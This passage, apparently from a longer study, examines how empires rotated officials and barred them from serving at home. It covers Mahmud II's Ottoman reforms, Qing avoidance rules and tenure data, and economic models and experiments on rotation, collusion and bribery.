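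The record of these families partly supports the idea of partnership. The Jalilis defended the frontier, the Azms protected the pilgrimage, and neither family tried to leave the empire. Pamuk adds that the Ottomans survived the eighteenth century, while the neighbouring Muslim empires of the Mughals and Safavids broke up. But a partner whom the government could not dismiss was a risk. The Jalilis and Azms accepted transfers, so the sultan kept his most important power over them, the power to remove them from their posts, which he had lost over Ali Pasha.

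### Mahmud II takes back the provinces

Mahmud II (1808–1839) had little reason to like arrangements that limited his authority. In the 1810s he began to break up the great families of Anatolia, often by waiting for the head of a family to die and then refusing to let his sons succeed him.

In 1820 Mahmud moved against Ali Pasha, then about eighty. Ali refused to step down, and an Ottoman army besieged him in Ioannina for some seventeen months before soldiers killed him in early 1822. The siege tied down troops that Mahmud needed when the Greeks revolted in 1821, and by 1830 southern Greece was independent. Greek nationalists had been planning a revolt anyway, but the attempt to remove an entrenched governor gave them a much better chance.

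Mahmud destroyed the janissaries in 1826 and replaced them with a new army. He abolished the last timars in 1831, and Jalili rule in Mosul ended in 1834. Pamuk writes that in the 1830s the government also took back many of the life-term tax farms. Mahmud could do this because he had a stronger army and better technology than his predecessors. He did not need to restore the old rotation system first, which suggests that frequent transfers had been more a result of central power than a source of it.

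Local knowledge was harder to replace. Around 1840, just after Mahmud's death, the government sent salaried collectors to take over from the tax farmers. Koh reports that they brought in less revenue than before at first, because they had to learn how to collect taxes in unfamiliar places. Pamuk attributes the failure of direct collection to the government's limited administrative capacity. Within a few years the government was selling tax farms again.

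## Avoidance and short tenure in Ming and Qing China

Almost every county magistrate in late imperial China, like the Ottoman tax collectors of around 1840, started work in a place he did not know. The Ming (1368–1644) and Qing (1644–1911) dynasties kept and tightened the Han dynasty's ban on serving at home, and moved officials on so quickly that many left before they had learned much. The magistrate was the lowest official whom the capital sent to govern a territory. By 1800 the empire had about 300 million people and only some 1,500 counties, so a typical magistrate was responsible for around 200,000 people.

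### Five hundred li from home

The first Ming emperor, who reigned from 1368 to 1398, went further than the Han and sent southerners to govern in the north and northerners in the south. His successors simplified the rule and only barred men from holding civil posts in their own provinces. Chinese provinces are as large as many European countries, so this usually took a man far from home. But someone who lived near a provincial border could still govern people he had grown up among.

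The Qing closed that gap in 1703 by barring magistrates from posts within 500 li (about 290 kilometres, or 180 miles) of home, even in another province. Officials measured the distance by road and counted back roads as well as the main post roads, so a candidate could not qualify by citing a longer route. If a man's family had moved, the ban applied to both the old home and the new one.

The ban on relatives prevented an official from serving under a close relative by blood or marriage. If an appointment put him in that position, the junior of the two had to move. The Han three-way exclusion was meant to prevent exchanges of favours between provinces, but it left posts empty. The Qing looked mainly at whether one relative had authority over another, which ruled out far fewer people.

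Like Roman law, the Ming and Qing codes dealt with ties that an official formed after he arrived. A magistrate who married a woman from his jurisdiction faced eighty strokes of the heavy stick. A magistrate who bought land or a house there faced fifty strokes of the light stick and lost his post and the property.

### Who could serve at home

Officials who ran government schools had little power, so they could serve in their home province, but not in their home prefecture, the unit above the county. The army applied a weaker version of the ban to junior officers. Until 1756, the magistrate of Qufu, the birthplace of Confucius, traditionally came from the Kong family, Confucius's descendants.

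Bannermen, members of the hereditary military households that had conquered China for the Qing, had their own version of the avoidance rule. These households were mostly Manchu, Mongol and Chinese. Many bannermen had relatives and land around Beijing, so they could not govern the surrounding province of Zhili without special permission (Chu and Saywell, *Career Patterns in the Ch'ing Dynasty*, 1984). The Qing emperors, who were Manchus themselves, also used a man's origin as a test of loyalty. A 1688 order reserved the top posts in Shaanxi, Shanxi and Gansu, near the northern and western frontiers, for Manchus.

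In the south-west, hereditary chieftains governed many non-Chinese peoples. The Yang family had held Bozhou, in modern Guizhou, for about seven centuries when its head, Yang Yinglong, went to war with the Ming in the 1590s. The government needed a very large army to defeat him in 1600. From 1726 the Yongzheng emperor replaced many chieftains with ordinary administrators, whom Chinese writers called "flowing officials" because they came and went. A revolt against the new administration broke out in Guizhou in 1735.

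### Four labels and a lottery

Until the 1720s the Board of Personnel in Beijing filled most county posts by drawing lots, which made it hard to buy a particular county but sent beginners to some of the most difficult ones. Koss (2017), in *Political Geography of Empire*, traces the solution to Jin Hong, a provincial official in remote Guangxi who wrote directly to the Yongzheng emperor in 1728. Jin proposed four labels for counties: *chong* for places on a busy route, *fan* for a heavy workload, *pi* for frequent tax arrears, and *nan* for a violent or unruly population. From 1732 the provincial governor chose magistrates for counties with three or four labels, and the Board kept most of the rest.

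In 1800 Ma Qipeng, a forty-year-old from Shaanxi, drew Juye county in Shandong at the monthly lottery outside the Tiananmen gate. He had no experience and no degree. He had bought his eligibility for office and paid extra to shorten the wait, although his later promotions suggest he did the job well. Koss found that among all 107 magistrates serving in Shandong that year, newcomers to office held 20 percent of the posts with four difficulty labels, 32 percent of those with three, and well over 60 percent of the routine ones. The labels therefore kept most beginners out of the hardest counties.

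Governors gradually took over many of the other appointments too. By Koss's count, the lottery decided at most 33 percent of magistrates' appointments in 1750, 22 percent in 1800 and 18 percent in 1850. The lottery assigned many candidates only to a province, and they waited in its capital until the governor found them a county. Yamamoto's Japanese study of requests for appointments finds that governors regularly asked for more than the rules allowed, partly to avoid leaving posts empty.

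The power to appoint magistrates also let a governor reward followers, as Ottoman governors had done with timars until Süleyman took away their power to grant them. Guo Tai, a governor of Shandong, had wealthy counties raised to priority status so that he could sell the posts. One magistrate spent 1,000 taels of silver on a jade plaque for him before a promotion and paid another 1,000 in cash afterwards. The court condemned Guo Tai to death in 1782 but left many of his changes in place for the rest of the dynasty.

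### How long officials stayed

The Ming reviewed officials after three, six and nine years, and in the early fifteenth century some stayed in one post for nine years or longer. Kuang Zhong, from Jiangxi, governed the rich prefecture of Suzhou for about twelve years from 1430. When he was due to leave, thousands of residents petitioned to keep him. By the sixteenth century, three years in a county was more typical.

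Qing officials moved faster still. Chu and Saywell give these figures for four kinds of provincial post:

| Office | Period | Left within one year | Left within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| County magistrate | 1644–1911 | 49.0% | 78.8% |
| Prefect | 1644–1911 | 46.7% | 76.1% |
| Provincial financial commissioner | 1796–1908 | 45.9% | 81.6% |
| Provincial judge | 1796–1908 | 40.1% | 89.6% |

Other records suggest that magistrates stayed longer in the eighteenth century. *Merit-based Recruitment and Government Performance* (Liu and Zhang, 2023) covers 9,984 appointments in just over 600 counties between 1736 and 1795. If its lists are nearly complete, a magistrate stayed about 3.6 years on average (600 counties × 60 years ÷ 9,984). But local lists may leave out temporary magistrates, who would bring the average down. Koss puts the average below three and a half years.

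Many of these magistrates left because they fell ill, lost their posts as a punishment, or went home for twenty-seven months to mourn a parent, not because the court wanted to keep them from forming local ties. In the mid-eighteenth century the court tried to slow the turnover by requiring three years in a post before a transfer and five before a promotion. According to Zhang Zhenguo (2018), governors kept asking for exceptions and the court soon had to loosen the rule.

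There is better evidence at the top that the court wanted men to move. Chu and Saywell studied 504 governors-general, who usually supervised two provinces each, and found that they stayed in each post for an average of two years and nine months. Tenures were longer in the first half-century of Qing rule. For Han Chinese, the ethnic majority, the average fell from four years and eleven months to three years during the Qianlong reign (1735–1796). Yet governors-general in that reign spent an average of over seven years in such posts altogether, two more than the average for the dynasty. The emperor evidently trusted them enough to keep appointing them, but preferred to move them between posts. Over the whole dynasty, only 8.9 percent returned to a governor-generalship they had held before.

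### A stranger in the county office

Ma Qipeng could probably understand most people in Juye, since people there and in his home area spoke northern dialects, but a northerner posted to Guangdong or Fujian could not follow a witness in court. In 1728 the Yongzheng emperor complained that officials and local people in such places could not understand each other, so they relied on clerks, who altered the messages they relayed. He ordered schools in both provinces to teach the official language, without much success.

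Clerks kept the tax registers and drafted the documents. The law limited a clerk to five years, but many stayed on under new names or passed the job to relatives. A county often had a legal quota of about a dozen clerks but could have hundreds. Most lived on fees from the public, as did the runners who delivered summonses and made arrests. About half of all magistrates left within a year, so a clerk who worked for two decades might serve under ten of them.

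Kuang Zhong had once been a clerk, so he knew what to expect from the clerks when he took office in Suzhou. For his first three days he pretended to understand nothing and approved whatever they recommended. Then he called them together, listed the decisions on which they had misled him, and had several of them beaten to death. Few new officials knew enough to try this, and most depended on their clerks for the daily work of the office.

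A Qing magistrate protected himself by hiring private secretaries, usually one for law and one for taxes. He paid them himself, and they could leave if they disagreed with him. Many came from Shaoxing, in Zhejiang, so they were also strangers to the district, but they knew the regulations and could check what the clerks wrote. Wang Huizu worked as a private secretary for more than thirty years before he became a magistrate in 1787. He advised other secretaries to ask about local customs with an open mind, because knowing the law was not enough. He recorded that a good legal secretary cost about 260 taels a year in the 1750s and as much as 800 in the 1780s. A magistrate's basic salary was 45 taels, so he had to cover the rest from a larger official allowance and from fees.

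The magistrate also needed the gentry, the local men with examination degrees. They could visit him socially as equals, and they raised money for bridges, settled disputes and led the militia. They were also best placed to tell him who was avoiding tax, but they often owned a good deal of land and so had a financial stake in what they told him.

Even some of the officials around the magistrate were local. The historian Tristan Brown finds in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* (2025) that low-ranking Qing officials who were not subject to the home-province ban together outnumbered magistrates, and in many cases stayed in post longer. His main example is the yin-yang officer, an official diviner who chose dates for ceremonies and building work, supervised the local fortune-tellers and sometimes helped with forensic investigations. In 1849, Nanbu county in Sichuan had twelve officials, including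 one yin-yang officer, and many more clerks and runners. Yin-yang officers received no salary and charged the public for their services. In 1903, an official elsewhere in Sichuan reported that they were extorting more than ten times the legal fees from local diviners.

Such people seldom left through promotion. *Fragmentation and Divergence*, a 2026 conference paper on the careers of 99,674 local officials between 1830 and 1905, reports that a difficult posting improved a magistrate's or prefect's chances of promotion but reduced those of his subordinates.

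Although magistrates relied on their staff, they still influenced how their counties were governed. Liu and Zhang used the lottery, which assigned men to counties roughly at random, to compare magistrates who had passed the higher examinations with those who had entered office in other ways, such as by purchase. When a disaster struck, counties under examination graduates were 1.54 percentage points more likely to provide relief, a rise of 28 percent. Under graduates, criminal cases also took about eighteen days less, and subordinates had fewer recorded offences. These differences would not be expected if the clerks had decided everything. Because the study compares only outsiders, it cannot show whether a local magistrate would have done better than either group.

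### Handbooks in place of acquaintance

A newly arrived official could learn about the area without asking anyone by reading its gazetteer. This was a handbook to a county or prefecture that covered its history, geography, customs, taxes, schools and notable people, among other subjects. Local scholars wrote it, often with the magistrate's support. In 1896 Chen Baozhen, the governor of Hunan and a native of Jiangxi, used gazetteer maps to plan a telegraph line that avoided good farmland and ancestral graves.

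Li, Liu and Ma (2026), in *Local Knowledge and State Development*, tested whether gazetteers made the state stronger. They counted 7,860 titles compiled between about 220 and 1842 and assigned them to 267 prefectures. For the period before 1842 they measured state power by each prefecture's share of the empire's taxes, its number of government schools and its number of courier stations. Their basic equation is

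*Y* = *β* ln *G* + controls + prefecture effect + year effect,

where *Y* is one of these measures and *G* is the number of gazetteers compiled by then. The prefecture effect removes permanent differences between places, such as being on the coast. The coefficient *β* therefore reflects whether a prefecture's government grew faster than others' as its gazetteers accumulated.

Doubling the number of gazetteers was associated with a rise in the tax share equal to 29 percent of the average. The corresponding figures were 35 percent for schools and 43 percent for courier stations. Prefectures with more gazetteers in 1842 also acquired more telegraph stations, post offices and modern schools by 1911, but these later results are less reliable because they compare different prefectures at a single point in time.

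Wealth might explain the link between gazetteers and schools, since rich, well-governed places could afford both. A county gazetteer printed in 1640 cost nearly ten times a magistrate's nominal annual salary. Li and colleagues controlled for population and the number of degree holders, and also compared county gazetteers with those covering the whole prefecture. A county took up 501 pages on average in its own gazetteer but only 151 in the prefectural one. The county gazetteers predicted a stronger state and the prefectural ones made no clear difference, as one would expect if detailed knowledge mattered more than money.

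They also predicted how many gazetteers a prefecture would compile from the number in neighbouring prefectures, since officials and scholars copied and competed with their neighbours. Most results held up, but the one for telegraph stations did not. The method assumes that neighbours' gazetteers were linked to a prefecture's government only through its own gazetteers. Neighbouring prefectures often prospered together, however, and controlling for region may not remove the whole effect. The Ming and Qing tax figures are also quotas that the centre set, so they show how much it expected to collect.

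The study makes it likely that written local knowledge helped officials govern, but it does not test the ban on serving at home, because the ban applied in all 267 prefectures. Gazetteers were an imperfect substitute for knowing local people. In the Ming and Qing, a new edition appeared only every 87 years on average. The compilers also came from the same families as the local landowners, so they were unlikely to list those families' untaxed fields.

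### Gu Yanwu's hereditary magistrates

Gu Yanwu (1613–1682), a scholar from near Suzhou who refused to serve the Qing, thought the system was backwards. He quoted an earlier writer's remark that officials no longer had hereditary fiefs but clerks did. In nine short essays on the county system, he proposed giving magistrates the same security.

Gu proposed that a new magistrate come from within 1,000 li, so that he knew local conditions, and serve three years on trial. If he did well he would receive the full post, and after three more successful three-year reviews he would keep it for life. When he grew old he could recommend a son, a younger brother or anyone else to succeed him, and his successor would also start on trial. A magistrate who failed would be exiled, and a corrupt one would be executed. Gu wanted to abolish most of the officials who supervised magistrates, leaving prefects,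 who would each oversee a few counties for a three-year term, and inspectors sent out each year.

Gu's argument rested on self-interest. An official who expected to leave would look after his own family, while one who could pass the county on to his son would repair its walls and protect its people as if they were his own property. Tiberius had wanted to keep governors in place because they would eventually have taken enough for themselves, whereas Gu thought long tenure would lead officials to invest in their counties.

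Gu answered the objection about revolt by arguing that a single county was too small to fight the state and that the prefect could call on neighbouring counties to suppress it. If the prefect rebelled, Gu wrote, his magistrates would not join him and risk offices that their sons could inherit. He also denied that a local man would have to favour his friends, pointing out that the Kong magistrates of Qufu had seldom got into trouble for greed or cruelty.

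Gu was probably right about revolt, because a magistrate had hardly any soldiers. But the hereditary office he proposed as a reward would have weakened the centre. A family that had run a county for three generations would control its tax registers and most of its jobs, and an inspector who visited once a year would depend on the family for information. Exile and execution would have frightened magistrates only if somebody could find out what they had done. The Qufu example is weak evidence, because the Kongs enjoyed the emperor's special favour and had an unusual reputation to protect.

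### Feng Guifen's attack on avoidance

Feng Guifen (1809–1874), also from Suzhou, attacked the home ban in a collection of reform essays he finished in 1861. He thought officials should serve closer to home. He argued that a man posted thousands of li away borrowed money for the journey, arrived in debt, could not understand the people and moved on before he learned to. Near home, he would care about his reputation among his neighbours, and his family would live with the consequences of what he did. Feng also wanted to get rid of the clerks and have villagers choose local headmen by writing names on slips of paper.

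The case for the ban is that officials who knew an area well also had ties there. In parts of Fujian and Guangdong, large lineages fought each other with spears and guns over land and water, and a magistrate from the area would have belonged to one of them or had relatives who did. Local ties also made it harder to enforce taxes. In 1661 the governor Zhu Guozhi, a bannerman, punished more than 13,000 degree holders in and around Suzhou for unpaid taxes. The campaign was brutal, and some of the men owed almost nothing, but a native of Suzhou would have found it hard to punish his own relatives and classmates.

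Both critics came from one of the most heavily taxed regions in China, where families like theirs stood to gain from friendlier magistrates. In 1863 Feng helped win a large tax cut for Suzhou and its neighbours. His complaints about debt and ignorance could still be valid, and many officials who supported the ban would have recognised them. His remedy is less convincing, because a longer stay would have dealt with most of the ignorance without putting a magistrate in charge of his own relatives. Kuang Zhong had shown at Suzhou what an outsider could do in twelve years.

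In 1898 the Guangxu emperor had Feng's essays circulated among his officials for comment. The ban remained in place after the discussion, and modern China has a version of it.

### The officials who rebelled before 1850

The most dangerous rebels of the early Qing had their own armies. Several generals who had left the Ming for the Qing changed sides again in 1648. The greatest threat came from Wu Sangui, a general from the north-east who had helped the Qing conquer China and had controlled Yunnan, in the far south-west, since 1659. He chose officials there and even sent some to posts in other provinces, while the central treasury paid for his troops. In 1673 the Kangxi emperor ordered him and two other regional princes to give up their territories. Wu killed the governor of Yunnan, Zhu Guozhi, who had earlier punished the Suzhou taxpayers, and started a war that lasted eight years. Wu was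 an outsider in Yunnan, so the home-area ban would not have excluded him. Regular transfers might have prevented the revolt, if the government had been strong enough to impose them before he established himself there.

For more than two centuries after that war, no governor or governor-general tried to take his province out of the empire. *All the Emperor's Men?* (Xi 2018) points out that governors in the early and middle Qing lacked the resources to rebel. They did not command the main banner forces, and the emperor could easily remove them. In an average year, 6.7 percent of governors were demoted or removed, and another 14 percent moved to a post of equal rank. An armed conflict in the province raised a governor's chance of demotion or removal by about five percentage points.

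Long service in one region did not always lead to rebellion. Nian Gengyao held high office in Sichuan and the north-west from 1709 and commanded the largest armies on the frontier. In 1725 the Yongzheng emperor turned against him and transferred him to Hangzhou, on the other side of the country. Nian obeyed, and a few months later the emperor ordered him to kill himself. Since Nian obeyed the transfer even after sixteen years, the short postings of ordinary governors cannot be the only reason for the peace.

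### Armies raised at home

The Taiping war (1851–1864), a religious uprising that killed at least twenty million people, broke this arrangement. The regular armies could not stop the rebels, who took Nanjing in 1853. Shortly before that, the court had asked Zeng Guofan, a senior official at home in Hunan mourning his mother, to help organise the local militia, but he built an army instead.

Zeng did the opposite of what the Song founders had done. Each commander in his Hunan army picked his own officers, and each officer recruited men he knew, usually from his own district, because Zeng wanted soldiers who would not abandon each other. If an officer died or left, his unit normally broke up. Zeng paid the soldiers partly from a new tax on goods in transit that provincial officials collected themselves. Li Hongzhang raised a second army on the same pattern in his home province of Anhui, farther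 east, in 1861–1862.

The court made both men governors-general and became more willing to rely on Han Chinese in troubled provinces. Xi finds that 85 percent of new governors were Han where there had been fighting the year before, compared with 70 percent elsewhere. In 1865 Li temporarily took charge of three provinces that included his native Anhui, which the rule of avoidance should have prevented.

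In 1870 Li became governor-general of Zhili. He held the post for most of the next twenty-five years, with a break to mourn his mother, while the average tenure was 3.4 years. He had troops from his home province, arsenals, a fleet and a large staff who owed him their careers. By the usual signs he was entrenched, and he was stationed next to the capital.

Neither Zeng Guofan nor Li Hongzhang turned against the dynasty. Zeng disbanded most of his army soon after recapturing Nanjing in 1864, and Li gave up his post in Zhili in 1895 after Japan had destroyed his fleet. Both believed in the order that had promoted them. Li's army also depended on money that other provinces sent on Beijing's instructions, so he could not have kept it for long if he had rebelled. The court continued to rotate most governors.

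Some historians see these armies as the beginning of the warlordism of the 1910s and 1920s, while others stress how much control Beijing kept. The events of 1900 support both views. When the court declared war on the foreign powers that summer, the governors-general at Nanjing, Wuchang and Guangzhou, Li among them, refused to take part and reached their own understanding with foreign consuls. But they still sent taxes to Beijing and said they were protecting the dynasty, and the court did not punish them.

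### Who took the provinces out in 1911

On 10 October 1911 soldiers mutinied at Wuchang, in Hubei, and within seven weeks fourteen provinces had broken with the Qing. Most of the men who first took charge were army officers or local politicians:

| First leader | Provinces | Native of the province? |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting governor | Jiangsu, Anhui, Guangxi | No |
| Army officer from elsewhere | Yunnan, Guizhou, Jiangxi, Fujian | No |
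| Local army officer | Hubei, Shaanxi, Shanxi | Yes |
| Local politician or revolutionary | Hunan, Zhejiang, Guangdong, Sichuan | Yes |

The three governors mostly reacted to events. Cheng Dequan, a Sichuanese who governed Jiangsu, declared independence at Suzhou after local leaders urged him to and it was clear that the troops would not fight. The governors of Anhui and Guangxi lost control to local men within weeks. In Shandong, the governor declared independence under pressure and withdrew the declaration less than two weeks later.

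Most of the other governors fled, died or handed over power. The governor-general at Wuchang escaped to a gunboat on the first night. Rebel soldiers in Shanxi shot their governor, who had been in the province for only a few weeks. As the emperors had intended, avoidance and short postings had left hardly any of these men with a following in the province they governed, so they had nobody to defend them when the garrison changed sides.

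Power had shifted to people the rules did not cover. Since 1901 the government had been building a modern army that recruited most of its soldiers locally and often kept officers in one province for years. From 1909 each province also had an elected assembly, where the gentry could meet and organise in public for the first time. In Sichuan, the assembly's president took over when the governor-general gave up power. Four of the first leaders were officers from other provinces, so being born locally was not essential in 1911, just as it had not been for the rebels of Roman Syria, and commanding local troops mattered more.

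Some of the new rulers were much harder to move than the governors they replaced. Yan Xishan, a twenty-eight-year-old officer from a village in northern Shanxi, became the province's military governor when its soldiers revolted. He held Shanxi, with interruptions, until 1949.

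## Models and laboratory tests of rotation since the 1980s

Economists have modelled rotation since the 1980s, and their results differ mainly because the models make different assumptions about what an official gains by staying. Some models favour rotation, but the theory in Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) implies that short postings can make officials greedier. Olson, an American economist, based the theory on what he had read about Feng Yuxiang, one of the many warlords who ruled parts of China in the 1910s and 1920s. Feng taxed people heavily, yet most of them seem to have preferred him to roving bandits like White Wolf, whose army he had defeated.

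### Bandits who stay and bandits who leave

Olson calls a warlord like Feng a stationary bandit. If he takes the whole harvest this year, nobody will plant next year, so he does better by taking part of it every year. He also gains from peace and good roads, because a ruler who collects a third of all income in taxes receives a third of any increase. Such a ruler gains by spending more on public works until the last coin spent raises income by only three coins.

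According to Olson, a ruler who expects to leave soon gains by seizing any property worth more than the taxes it will yield while he is in power. If a herd of cattle is worth 100 silver coins and yields 10 a year in tax, a ruler with three years left collects 30 coins by taxing the herd and 100 by seizing it. Taxing would bring him more only if he expected to stay in power for more than ten years.

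Olson was writing about rulers with nobody above them. Sng applies his idea to China, where a secure emperor had reason to limit what he took, but his officials had shorter horizons and a smaller stake in the country's future. On this view, rotation turns governors into what Olson called roving bandits, who take what they can before moving on, unless the centre can catch and punish them. Gu Yanwu had used much the same reasoning to argue for hereditary magistrates.

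Knowing when he will leave may affect an official more than the number of years he serves. Goldberg and Milchtaich (2013), in *Property Rights Under Administrator-Dictators*, compare two men whom James II of England appointed to rule Massachusetts with nearly the same powers. Joseph Dudley, from a leading local family, governed for about seven months in 1686 and helped launch a bank that would lend paper money against land. His successor, Edmund Andros, a soldier from Guernsey, declared the colony's land titles invalid and made owners pay to have them confirmed. Colonists complained that confirming a plot worth less than £200 could cost more than £50. The bank's partners gave up in July 1688.

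Dudley had less time in office, but he owned thousands of acres and expected to remain a leading man in Massachusetts all his life, while Andros could expect to leave within a few years. Colonial governors of the period served five years on average, and only 15 percent lasted more than six.

In Goldberg and Milchtaich's model, a ruler decides each year whether to help a landowner invest or to seize the land. Let *b* be the ruler's yearly profit from helping, *C* his gain from seizing the land, *p* the chance that he is still in power next year, and *d* the value he puts today on a coin he will receive in a year. If *p* never changes, holding back pays as long as

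*C* < *b*/(1 − *dp*).

With *d* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.9, the land is safe unless seizing it is worth more than about seven years' profit. An Ottoman governor-general of the 1630s had only about a 40 percent chance of keeping his post for a year, which would lower the threshold to about 1.6 years' profit.

A known maximum term removes any reason for the ruler to delay seizing the land. He will seize it in the last possible year because he has nothing to wait for. The owner foresees this and does not invest the year before, so the ruler gains nothing by waiting that year either. The same reasoning carries back to his first year. In the model, recall at an unpredictable time therefore works better than a published limit, provided that recall is not too likely in any one year.

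The two governors of Massachusetts are only weak evidence for this, because they differed in religion and career as well as prospects, and Andros was also rewarding friends he had brought from New York. Dudley's conduct does not support the case for local rulers either. His council made the notes of his own bank legal tender, the kind of favour that a home-area ban is supposed to prevent.

### Paying a governor not to rebel

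The economist Roger Myerson (2015), in *Moral Hazard in High Office and the Dynamics of Aristocracy*, models a prince who has to deter his governors from rebelling as well as from stealing in secret. A governor stays loyal only if he expects at least as much from the prince as he could get by betrayal.

Suppose a revolt is worth 100 to the governor. The prince could keep him loyal with a large salary every year, but it is cheaper to promise him 100 when he retires, because the same promise deters him in every year until then. When the governor retires, however, the prince no longer needs him and can avoid paying by dismissing him on a false charge. A governor who knew what had happened to Yue Fei after he gave up his army would not put much trust in such a promise.

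In *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), Myerson considers the same temptation in a ruler's dealings with the captains who put him in power. One remedy is a court or council where the ruler's chief supporters meet regularly. If he cheats one of them, the others find out and stop trusting him, so he risks losing his throne.

The prince can therefore defer rewards only up to what his governors trust him to pay. Myerson finds that in the long run high officials can become an entrenched aristocracy with low turnover. The prince in this model accepts entrenchment, which usually looks like a failure of control, because it is the cheapest way to keep his governors loyal.

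Rotation helps in this setting if a governor gathers followers and money each year, so that a revolt becomes more valuable the longer he stays. An early transfer then lets the prince promise him less. If the value of a revolt depends instead on how many soldiers the province has, as the Roman cases suggest, every new governor needs as large a promise as the last one, and rotation only increases the number of people the prince must reward.

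Rotation is also safer when an official near the end of his term expects to move to an attractive post. Early Tang frontier commanders could hope to become chief ministers, while Caesar in 49 BC expected to be prosecuted.

Myerson (2024) argues in *Local Politics in Nations and Empires* that a stable autocracy needs two kinds of privileged people: "mandarins", who move around the provinces and depend on the centre, and "gentry", who stay in their districts. The mandarins keep the state together, but people invest in land and trade only if they expect to stay and trust the state to protect them. Rotation does less economic damage in such a state because the people making long-term investments are not the ones who move. Under the Qing, magistrates moved while the gentry stayed.

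### Transfers and the cost of starting again

A government may want to move people even if it does not fear revolt or theft. Ickes and Samuelson (1987), in *Job transfers and incentives in complex organizations*, use the ratchet effect to explain why Soviet enterprises and the American military regularly transferred staff who had just learned their jobs. An employer who does not know how much a job can produce will raise the target after a good year, so a worker in an easy job has a reason to hide how easy it is.

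In a simple example, a county could yield 120 units of tax but has a quota of 100. A magistrate who sends in 120 earns praise this year but faces a quota of 120 next year. If he expects to stay, he sends in 100 and works less. If the government is about to transfer him, he may as well send in 120, since his successor will have to meet the new quota. The government also learns what the county can yield, which the Chinese court in Weber's description did not know.

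This works only if the magistrate's reward depends on what he delivers now and the government can check the amount. He must also be unable to raise this year's figure by damaging next year's, for example by taking the peasants' seed grain. Ickes and Samuelson weigh the better incentives against the loss of job-specific skills at each transfer.

*The governor's dilemma*, by Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, describes a more general conflict between competence and control. Rulers need competent agents, but such agents are hard to control because rulers depend on them, and controlling them makes them less effective.

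A simple calculation shows how this trade-off can determine the length of a term. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real government. Suppose an official's competence after *t* years in a post is 1 − *e*^(−*t*), where 0 means he knows nothing about the place and 1 means he knows everything useful. He reaches 0.63 after one year and 0.95 after three. His average over a term of *T* years is

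1 − (1 − *e*^(−*T*))/*T*.

We then subtract a risk penalty of 0.05*T*, because the official becomes more dangerous the longer he stays. The last column of the table doubles that penalty.

| Term in years | Average competence | Minus 0.05*T* | Minus 0.10*T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
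| 10 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.10 |

The best term is about 4.3 years with the lower risk penalty and about 2.8 years with the higher one. The 4.3-year term falls within the three to five years that Maecenas recommends to Augustus in Cassius Dio's history, but other numbers in the model would have given a different result. Small departures from the best term make little difference. With the lower penalty, any term from three to six years scores within 0.03 of the best, while a one-year term scores much worse.

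The best term depends on the assumptions. If officials learn half as fast, perhaps because they do not speak the local dialect, the best term at the lower risk cost rises from 4.3 to about 5.5 years. If instead each new arrival steals a fixed amount worth 0.2, as in Tiberius's story about the flies, the best term is about 4.8 years. If the danger comes only from the size of the garrison and does not grow with time in post, the calculation gives no reason to limit the term.

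### Deals between inspectors and the people they inspect

The French economist Jean Tirole's model of collusion gives a clearer argument for moving officials. He published it in 1986, after a less technical version in the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985). The model has three levels: a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent who does the work. In one of his examples, the supervisor is a production engineer who checks a sample of a worker's output and reports the number of faulty pieces to the owner.

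If the engineer and the worker cannot make private deals, the owner can pay the engineer a fixed wage, so that he gains nothing by lying, and pay the worker less when the engineer reports more faults. But if they can make private deals, a worker who would lose 100 from an honest report can offer the engineer a favour worth 50 to hide the faults, and both are better off. In one simple version of the model, this makes the engineer's reports worthless, and the owner would do better not to hire him.

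The favours are often non-monetary. Workers can avoid making trouble for their foreman, and a defence contractor can hire the civil servant who used to inspect it. Nobody can enforce such a bargain in court, so it depends on trust, which repeated dealings make easier. Tirole concludes that organisations may want to keep some working relationships short, and suggests making supervisors switch agents relatively often. His examples are France's mobile senior civil servants and the use of outside consultants.

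A long relationship between the supervisor and the principal could in theory work against collusion. Tirole thinks it usually has less effect than a long relationship between the supervisor and the worker, because the worker knows whether the engineer supervising him kept his side of the bargain and the owner does not. Senior people also tend to move more often than their subordinates. A governor's ministers in the capital likewise changed while the local landowners stayed.

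*A note on hierarchies and bureaucracies* (2010) argues that Tirole's 1986 article contains a mistake. Any such mistake probably does not weaken the case for moving supervisors, because Tirole makes that case mostly in words, observing that people keep secret bargains more easily when they expect to meet again. Rotation should therefore work best against deals that depend on future favours and do little about a bribe that both sides settle on the spot.

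### Abbink's bribery experiment

In June 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation of staff in posts at risk of corruption. Nobody had good evidence that this would help, since corrupt officials hide what they do and governments often introduce several reforms at once after a scandal, which makes their separate effects hard to tell apart. The economist Klaus Abbink tested the idea in an experiment at the University of Bonn in March 1999. He described it in *Staff Rotation* (1999) and published it in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

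Each session had eighteen people, mostly students. Half played firms and half played officials, but the instructions called them player 1 and player 2 and never mentioned bribery. In each of thirty rounds, a firm could offer an official nothing or between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost the firm 2 talers even if the official refused. If she accepted, she received three times the amount offered.

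The official then chose between two decisions. The honest one gave each player 36 talers, before counting any bribe. The bad one gave the firm 56 and the official 30, and took 3 talers from each of the sixteen other people in the session. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3 percent risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to stop playing. A pair that bribed in all thirty rounds had about a 9 percent chance of being caught.

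Repeated dealings gave an official a reason to return a bribing firm's favour. After taking a bribe of 6 talers, she ended the round with 54 talers if she decided honestly and 48 if she returned the favour. If she was never going to meet the firm again, deciding honestly gained her 6 talers. But if she expected another bribe in the next round, returning the favour was worthwhile, because a round with a successful bribe left her 12 talers better off than a round without one.

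Abbink randomly re-matched firms and officials every round and did not tell them whom they were playing. He compared the results with those of an earlier experiment he had run with two colleagues, in which the same pairs played together throughout.

| | Fixed pairs | New pairs each round | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered, in talers | 2.93 | 1.65 | −43.7% |
| Rounds with a bad decision | 43.3% | 14.3% | −67% |
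| Average earnings per person per round, in talers | 29.59 | 32.22 | +8.9% |

Bad decisions fell by more than bribes did because officials who received an offer were also less likely to return the favour. Many took the money and decided honestly, and firms became less willing to pay. Officials did not turn down offers noticeably more often.

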